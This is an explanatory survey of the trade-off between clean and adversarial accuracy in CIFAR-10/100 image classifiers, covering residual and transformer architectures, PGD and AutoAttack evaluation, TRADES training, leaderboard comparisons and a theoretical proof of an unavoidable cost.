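# Clean accuracy and robustness in CIFAR-scale networks: the trade-off and how architecture shifts it

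## The networks, the attacks and the two kinds of accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs but badly on ones that someone has altered to fool them, even when the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. These altered pictures are usually called adversarial examples. Networks can be trained to resist many of them, but the resistant networks tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Researchers are still working out how large that loss of accuracy is, whether it is avoidable, and how far the design of the network can reduce it.

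Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs the images within a stated limit, and the figure means very little unless both the attack and the limit are given. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment that later work uses as a baseline. After ordinary training, its network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% on a standard dataset. After training on adversarial examples, the same design had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 percentage points, and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a strong attack.

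### The images and the networks

Most of this research uses two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. The classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so it has only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, and accuracies on it are much lower. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives each image as 3,072 numbers.

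The networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters, here nearly always 3 by 3, over a stack of maps called channels. Each value in an output channel is a weighted sum of the values under the filter in all the input channels. The networks apply a simple nonlinear function between convolutions, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, met a puzzle when they stacked more of these layers. On CIFAR-10 a plain network of 56 layers had a higher error than one of 20 layers, and it had it on the training images too, so overfitting could not be the explanation. In principle the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution. The remedy was to make passing the input through the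 default:

$$\text{output} = x + g(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to a block of layers and $g$ is what the layers compute. In the basic block, these layers are two 3×3 convolutions. A shortcut connection with no weights carries $x$ past them. If adding $g$ wouldn't help, training only has to push it towards zero. Both terms must have the same shape to be added, so where the shape changes, the shortcut either fills the missing channels with zeros or applies a 1×1 convolution. For deeper networks, He and colleagues also designed a bottleneck block, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution works on the reduced set and another 1×1 convolution restores the original number.

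Each convolution is paired with batch normalisation. During training, this subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps signals at a steady size through many layers and somewhat reduces overfitting. At test time the mean and standard deviation are stored constants, so the operation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Kaiming He and colleagues put batch normalisation after each convolution and before the ReLU, while many later CIFAR networks put normalisation and ReLU before the convolution.

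Nearly all the CIFAR versions start with a single 3×3 convolution, followed by three stages of residual blocks. The stages work on maps of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions, and the number of channels doubles each time the map shrinks, from 16 to 32 to 64 in the original networks. The network then averages each channel over all its positions, and a last layer turns the averages into one raw score per class, called the logit. A network with $n$ basic blocks in each stage has $6n+2$ layers. He and colleagues used $n=18$ to build a 110-layer network, which had a test error of 6.43% on CIFAR-10.

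Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, kept the three stages and multiplied their channels by a factor $k$, to $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$. In their notation, WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and $k=10$, so its stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. A 3×3 convolution from $c$ channels to $c$ channels has $9c^2$ weights, so going from 16 channels to 160 raises the number of weights from 2,304 to 230,400. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million weights. It misclassified 4.17% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 20.50% of the CIFAR-100 ones. In a separate comparison, with different image preprocessing, it beat a thin residual network of 1,001 layers by 0.92 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on CIFAR-100.

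ResNeXt, the design of Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, changes the inside of the block. It replaces $g$ with a sum of $C$ parallel paths of identical shape:

$$\text{output} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{C} T_i(x)$$

In Xie and colleagues' main example, the ResNeXt block receives 256 channels and has 32 paths. Each path reduces the input to 4 channels, applies a 3×3 convolution and expands the result back to 256. This is mathematically equivalent to a single bottleneck with 128 inner channels whose 3×3 convolution runs in 32 separate groups of 4, which is the form they implemented. Each channel in that convolution receives input only from its own group, which saves enough weights to make the block wider at nearly the same size. An ordinary bottleneck with 64 inner channels has $256\cdot 64 + 9\cdot 64\cdot 64 + 64\cdot 256 = 69{,}632$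 weights, and the ResNeXt block with 128 has $32\,(256\cdot 4 + 9\cdot 4\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 256) = 70{,}144$.

For CIFAR, Xie and colleagues built ResNeXt-29, which has three stages of three blocks each. The version with 8 groups of 64 channels has 34.4 million weights and misclassified 3.65% of CIFAR-10 images and 17.77% of CIFAR-100 images. It made fewer errors than WRN-28-10, which is about the same size, but they took the WRN figures from published results and did not retrain that network on their own schedule. They ran no attacks, so their results don't show whether the advantage holds after adversarial training.

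### What the attacker may change

A threat model is the set of perturbations that an attacker may use. CIFAR research nearly always defines it by a distance. Write $\delta$ for the list of 3,072 changes to an image. Under the l-infinity threat model, no single value may change by more than a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Under the l2 threat model, the limit applies to the overall length of the change, and the attacker can distribute it at will:

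$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard that fixes these limits at 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on both CIFAR datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network completely.

The limit of 8/255 comes from the way computers store images, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. In a pixel with red 120, green 200 and blue 40, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208, and blue from 32 to 48. Each change is at most about 3% of the full range, which a person would hardly see in one pixel. But the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once, and may choose the direction of each change separately.

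An l2 budget of 0.5, by contrast, allows a change of half the full range to a single value, or of only about 2.3/255 to every value if spread evenly. An l-infinity perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so it makes no sense to rank one network's l2 result against another's l-infinity result.

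### From PGD to AutoAttack

Strictly, a network is robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation. Checking this exactly is computationally intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but an attack can miss perturbations that a better one might find, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value.

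The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means computing how the loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) depends on the weights, and adjusting the weights to lower it. PGD holds the weights still, computes how the loss depends on the image, and adjusts the image to raise it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

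Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the limit back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed set.

Suppose earlier steps have moved the pixel above from its clean values of 120, 200 and 40 to 127, 197 and 40, in units of 1/255. The step size is 2, and each value can move at most 8 from its clean value. The gradient at the three current values is +0.5, −0.02 and +0.0001. The attack uses only the signs, so it adds 2 to red, subtracts 2 from green and adds 2 to blue, which gives 129, 195 and 42. Red is now 9 away from its clean value, so the projection pulls it back to 128. Green is 5 away and blue is 2 away, so both stay, and the step ends at 128, 195 and 42. The attack updates all 3,072 values in this way, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

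The number of steps an attack takes affects how far it lowers accuracy. The same adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Running PGD for more steps does not fix all of its failures, however. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced these failures to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, and criticised the habit of relying on this one attack. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the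 network's predictions, made PGD effective again. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where a defence appears robust because the attack cannot get useful gradients from it.

Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
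- APGD-DLR uses the same scheme with a loss made from a ratio of differences between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims in turn at each of the nine most plausible wrong classes.
- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

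The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic defences from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE alone and zero under AutoAttack.

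The correction is much smaller for networks with plain adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public network from 47.04% to 44.04%. So an old PGD number for such a network is probably a few points too high, while one for an unusual defence could be wrong by almost any amount. AutoAttack therefore replaced PGD as the standard test. RobustBench adopted it, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the latest survey of that leaderboard, still relies on it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test, so RobustBench excludes defences that a fixed test evaluates poorly, such as networks with random components, and invites attacks tailored to particular defences.

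Some images attacked within the 8/255 budget may no longer fit their label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small trial with human viewers that this was true of about 10% of the images AutoAttack produced against their best network. This threat model assumes that attacks leave an image's true class unchanged, so if that estimate holds up, a robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target.

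### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues asked for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$S$ is the threat model. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on the images that the attack produces. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image in a batch, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update for smooth functions and exact maxima. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Bartoldson and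 colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as a normal one, which helps explain why so much of this research uses 32-by-32 images.

The min-max objective has no dial for choosing between clean and robust accuracy, apart from the perturbation limit itself. TRADES, a training objective from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from an identity:

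$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. In Mądry and colleagues' example, natural error is 12.7% and the attack exposes a boundary error of 41.5%. These add up to a robust error of 54.2%, so most of the failures under attack are images that the network classifies correctly without the perturbation.

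Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbations of $x$. The left term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right term penalizes changes in the output under perturbation, without using the label. The weight $\beta$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$) sets the balance between them. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training. If $\beta$ is very large, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every image, which makes it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

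### Noise without an attacker

Images can also be degraded by accident. Random noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, often drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Common corruptions include such noise as well as blur, weather effects such as fog, and compression damage. Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted test images that a network classifies correctly. CIFAR-10-C is the usual benchmark for common corruptions, and RobustBench averages corruption accuracy over their types and severities.

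This is an average case, because the noise isn't chosen to suit the network. Robust accuracy is a worst case, in which the network fails on an image if any allowed perturbation makes it misclassify that image. The difference is very large in high dimensions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with weights of equal size $w$. If each value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about $w\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or $55\,w\epsilon$. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the score by $3072\,w\epsilon$, about 55 times as much.

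The gap between clean and robust accuracy also appears in real networks, which are not weighted sums. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a network to keep its output stable under random Gaussian noise. The trained network had an accuracy of 94.64% on clean images and 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### Two costs and a curve

A clean accuracy of 87% for a robust network is hard to judge on its own. Bunzel therefore uses the accuracy gap, which is the robust network's clean accuracy minus that of a normally trained reference network. The gap depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the reference is the best CIFAR-10 classifier on record, the gap combines the effect of robust training with the effect of using a different architecture. Using the same architecture with normal training as the reference isolates the effect of robust training.

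The training effect is the clean accuracy of a robustly trained network minus that of the same architecture after normal training. The architecture effect is the clean accuracy of a modified network minus that of the baseline network under the same training. For both, a negative number means a loss of clean accuracy. The figures in the table are invented and are in per cent.

| Network | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Cost of robust training |
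|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 | 85 | −10 |
| Modified | 94 | 87 | −7 |
| Cost of the architecture change | −1 | +2 | |

The modification lowers accuracy by 1 point in an ordinary classifier and raises it by 2 points in a robust one. The modified robust network (87) scores 8 points below the normally trained baseline (95). That difference combines a 10-point loss from robust training with the 2-point gain from the modification, so it doesn't measure either effect alone.

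The table still leaves out robust accuracy, and a network can gain clean accuracy simply by giving up some robustness. The trade-off curve deals with this. It is the set of pairs of clean and robust accuracy that one architecture reaches as the training objective varies. Zhang and colleagues traced one for ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 by varying $\beta$, with a limit of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

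| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As $\beta$ increases, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the network's clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises its robust accuracy by 18. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

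An architecture that gains one accuracy but loses some of the other may only have moved along such a curve, as the baseline would with a different $\beta$. A real improvement shifts the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues also trained WRN-34-10, the architecture of Mądry and colleagues, under the same attack and limit. At $\beta=6$ it reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy at $\beta=2$, but its robust accuracy is 8.4 points lower and did not exceed 50.64% at any $\beta$ they tried.

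## How much clean accuracy published robust models give up

The ResNet-18 curve covers one network in one set of experiments. The widest comparison is VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026. It covers 186 robust models from RobustBench, 156 of them on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and measures how far each one's clean accuracy falls below several normally trained references. One reference is the best normally trained classifier on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The top accuracies listed are 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. Another reference is the robust model's own architecture, trained normally. Bunzel took the accuracies for this reference from architecture papers and open-source projects, and used a related architecture's figure when none had been published.

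| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean (%) | Mean robust (%) | Gap to best normal model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |

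More than a third of the 12-point gap on CIFAR-10 disappears when robust models are compared with normal classifiers of similar architecture. That part comes from the networks robustness researchers choose, mostly wide residual networks of a 2016 design, rather than from robust training. The rest is close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues measured on a single network. Matching models by year instead leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 11.92 points, because normal classifiers had already reached 99.50% accuracy in 2020.

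The l2 gap is about half as large, which Bunzel attributes to the weaker attack budget. The CIFAR-100 gap is much larger in percentage points, but normal networks also make far more mistakes on CIFAR-100, so the relative increase in errors is smaller. The average error rate rises from about 5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10, a factor of 2.5, and from about 23% to 37% for the ten exact matches on CIFAR-100, a factor of 1.6.

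### How good the matches are

About half the matches (94 of 184) are approximations. The most important is for WRN-70-16, an architecture common at the top of the leaderboard. Bunzel found no published accuracy for a normally trained version, so he used WRN-40-8's 95.34% instead. His list also includes WRN-28-10, which reaches 96.0% with about a seventh of WRN-70-16's weights. A normally trained WRN-70-16 would probably do at least as well, so the CIFAR-10 gap for these models is probably understated by 0.7 points or more. The same substitution explains why one robust model on the l2 leaderboard appears to beat its normal counterpart by 0.40 points. Compared with 96.0%, it would trail by 0.26 points.

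On CIFAR-100 the substitution seems to have erred in the other direction, overstating the gap. Bunzel puts a WRN-70-16 variant with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its matched reference, so the reference must be 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WRN-40-8. On CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The largest matched gap on the CIFAR-100 board, 34.48 points, implies the same 95.34% reference if it belongs to the WRN-70-16 that RobustBench lists with 60.86% clean accuracy. Giving the board's six single-network WRN-70-16 entries a reference of 80.75% would lower the average gap from 17.47 to about 15.2 points. The 13.96-point gap from exact matches is therefore the better estimate, though it is based on ten models.

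Even when the architectures match exactly, the measured accuracy gap is imprecise, because a normally trained model's accuracy depends on the training recipe. RobustBench lists a normally trained WRN-28-10 at 94.78%, 1.2 points below the figure Bunzel uses. Several of his figure captions also contradict his tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables agree with the leaderboard, so the captions must be wrong.

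Five entries on the CIFAR-10 board hardly belong in an average. Four have less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the fifth, a five-layer network built for provable robustness, has only 44.73% clean accuracy. Leaving out all five barely changes the mean clean accuracy (to 87.8%) and raises the mean robust accuracy to 55.9%. They affect the extremes more, as one of them, a ResNet-18 with 1.35% robust accuracy, has the smallest gap among the exact matches, at 2.18 points.

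### The top of the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. By that measure, the best l-infinity entry on CIFAR-10 from each year is:

| Year | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Architecture | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | WRN-34-10 | none |
| 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | WRN-28-10 | extra data |
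| 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 | WRN-70-16 | extra data |
| 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 | WRN-70-16 | extra data |
| 2022 | 91.58 | 65.79 | WRN-A4 | extra data |
| 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

WRN-A4 and RaWRN are modified wide residual networks. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues is the 2024 leader. With the MeanSparse module added, that network reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel counts this version as the most robust model, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

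Clean and robust accuracy rose together over these years. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench average 93.65% on clean images, six points above the average for the whole leaderboard. This is more likely because the leading groups used bigger networks, more images and longer training, all of which can raise both accuracies, than because robustness improves clean accuracy. For one network with a fixed training budget, raising $\beta$ still trades one accuracy for the other.

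Robust accuracy can still rise above 73.71%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that it plateaus near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

As of April 2026 the board had no entries from 2025 or 2026, but one later result exceeds 75.28%. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of existing robust networks with one that picks the class whose prototype, a typical feature vector, is nearest to the image's features. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. It is too early to call this a record. Wang tested on a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The prototypes also depend partly on the other images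 in the batch and on a hard choice of class that gives attackers poor gradients. Wang acknowledges the gradient problem and attacked smoother versions of the network to get around it, but tailored attacks from other researchers could still lower the figure. Because robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points while clean accuracy fell by 1.8, the change could also be a move along the trade-off curve.

### Vision transformers

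Every leader in the table is a wide residual network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) challenged that dominance in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches, here 2 by 2 pixels, and in each layer updates every patch using information from all the others. Earlier robust ViTs had done worse than the best convolutional networks on CIFAR. Wu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and trained their ViTs with TRADES on 50 million synthetic images that an earlier group had used for WRN-70-16. Training length is usually measured in epochs, and an epoch is normally one pass through the training set.

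| Network | Weights (millions) | Synthetic images (millions) | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 50 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| WRN-94-16 | over 302 | 300 | 10,000 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The last ViT beats WRN-94-16 by 2.1 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 points in robust accuracy, using a sixth as many synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, against 75.22% and 42.67% for WRN-70-16. These results are strong evidence that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier doesn't have to stay below 95% on clean images.

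How much of this is due to the architecture is less certain. ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16 were trained on the same images for the same number of epochs, but Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), lowered $\beta$ from 5 to 3 and used much stronger label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers. In their tuning runs, ViT-B/2 reached 93.03% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy with $\beta=5$ and a label smoothing of 0.1, the settings they used for their own wide residual network. This is close to WRN-70-16's result, 0.2 points lower on clean images and 0.4 higher under attack. The optimiser doesn't explain the rest, at least for convolutional networks, since switching WRN-28-10 to the new one changed neither accuracy by more than about 0.1 points.

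The smaller ViT's clearest advantage at equal training length is efficiency, since it roughly matched WRN-70-16 with a third of the weights and a little over half the computation per image. Training length accounts for more of the headline figure, as going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs raised ViT-L/2's robust accuracy by 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues did not train WRN-70-16 for 10,000 epochs on the same images.

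### Mixing a robust and a normal classifier

A different way to recover clean accuracy is to keep both kinds of network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, convert the logits of each into class probabilities and average them:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

This works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. A robust classifier can therefore correct the normal classifier when an attacker has made it confidently wrong. MixedNUTS gives the normal classifier's chosen class a probability of 1. The robust classifier overrides that choice only if it gives its own top class a probability more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than the one it gives the normal classifier's choice.

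With $\alpha=0.6$, the required lead is 0.67. In this example, with invented probabilities, the normal classifier labels an attacked cat picture "dog", but the robust one gives cat 0.80 and dog 0.05. The mixture gives cat 0.48 and dog 0.43, which is correct. On a clean cat picture, the robust classifier wrongly gives dog 0.45 and cat 0.35, while the normal one answers "cat". The mixture gives cat 0.61 and dog 0.27, so the normal classifier's answer corrects the mistake. If $\alpha$ were below one half, the required lead would exceed 1 and the robust classifier could never override the normal one.

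The earlier *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that averaging probabilities gives a better trade-off than averaging logits. Bai and colleagues added a transformation of the robust classifier's logits that has three adjustable numbers and requires no retraining of either network. It widens the difference in confidence between the robust classifier's right and wrong answers.

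On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, while its robust component alone has 93.27% and 71.07%. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points, to 83.08%, and robust accuracy falls by 0.87 points. An earlier mixture, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), uses an extra trained network to set the weights. On CIFAR-100, it gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy. Its 95.23% on CIFAR-10 is the highest clean accuracy on the l-infinity leaderboard, though Bunzel credits that result to MixedNUTS.

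Bai and colleagues attacked their mixture with versions of AutoAttack adapted to it, so the robust figures are more trustworthy than those from a standard test alone. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a mixture of two WRN-34-10 networks, one trained normally and one with TRADES at $\beta=6$, had a better trade-off curve than single TRADES networks trained at intermediate values of $\beta$. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the original TRADES network, although they suspect that its training schedule didn't suit its size.

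These mixtures recover much of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 with little loss of robustness, but they don't show that a single network now gives up less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. In the leaderboard versions, the normal component is a strong classifier that also learned from extra data, so comparing the mixture with a normal WRN-40-8, as VanillaBench does for WRN-70-16, means little.

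### Why the leaderboard cannot isolate architecture

Published models differ in many ways at once, so comparing their leaderboard scores doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. RobustBench lists one WRN-70-16 with 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy, and another, trained differently, with 93.25% and 70.69%. The gap is about 8 points on clean images and 13.5 under attack. A smaller 18-layer residual network trained with 100 million synthetic images scores higher than the weaker WRN-70-16 on both measures (87.35% and 58.50%).

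Averaging over many models does not separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because the two changed together. Groups with enough compute to train WRN-70-16 often also had enough to use tens of millions of synthetic images, and newer designs arrived with newer training methods. Researchers also choose which model to submit and where on its trade-off curve to stop. VanillaBench matches architectures for a different purpose, to estimate how much clean accuracy a given network loses through robust training, and even then it compares models at very different levels of robustness.

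The closest thing to a controlled comparison near the top of the leaderboard is between WRN-70-16 and its modified version, RaWRN-70-16, both trained with 50 million synthetic images. RaWRN-70-16 is 0.02 percentage points more accurate on clean images and 0.38 points more accurate under attack.

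## Mathematical arguments about whether robustness must cost accuracy

In matched comparisons, robust training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points, but these comparisons can't show whether a better method would avoid the loss. Theorists have studied that question using invented data distributions simple enough that they can work out the best possible classifier exactly. They have proved that robustness must reduce accuracy under some assumptions about the data but need not under others. Most of the disagreement is over which assumptions fit real images.

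### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The best-known argument for an unavoidable cost comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their distribution has two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example consists of $d+1$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

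The first feature agrees with the label most of the time. Each of the others is Gaussian, with its mean shifted slightly towards the label, by $\eta$. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$.

With $d=900$, $\eta=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and $p=0.95$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or 0.033. Zero is three standard deviations from the mean, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If the attacker subtracts $0.2y$ from every weak feature, the mean of the average becomes $-0.1y$ and its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't alter its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

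No cleverer combination of the features escapes the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

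The proof works because the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $b$ its error rate on those where it disagrees. The classifier's clean error is then $pa + (1-p)b$.

Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right. The result looks just like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. On such clean examples the right answer is to follow the weak features, and the classifier fails to do so with probability $b$. Under attack the right answer is to follow the strong feature, so the classifier is right with that same probability $b$. By the same reasoning, when the strong feature is wrong, the classifier is right under attack with probability $a$. Therefore

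$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pb + (1-p)a \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa + (1-p)b\big)$$

The second inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half. The bracket on the right is the clean error, which is at most $\delta$.

Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. Ordinary training uses any feature that correlates with the label. Robust training has to give up the features that an attacker can reverse, and loses the accuracy they provided. Extra data doesn't help, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

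They found the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. An l-infinity attack lowers a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds about $\epsilon$. The normally trained classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy.

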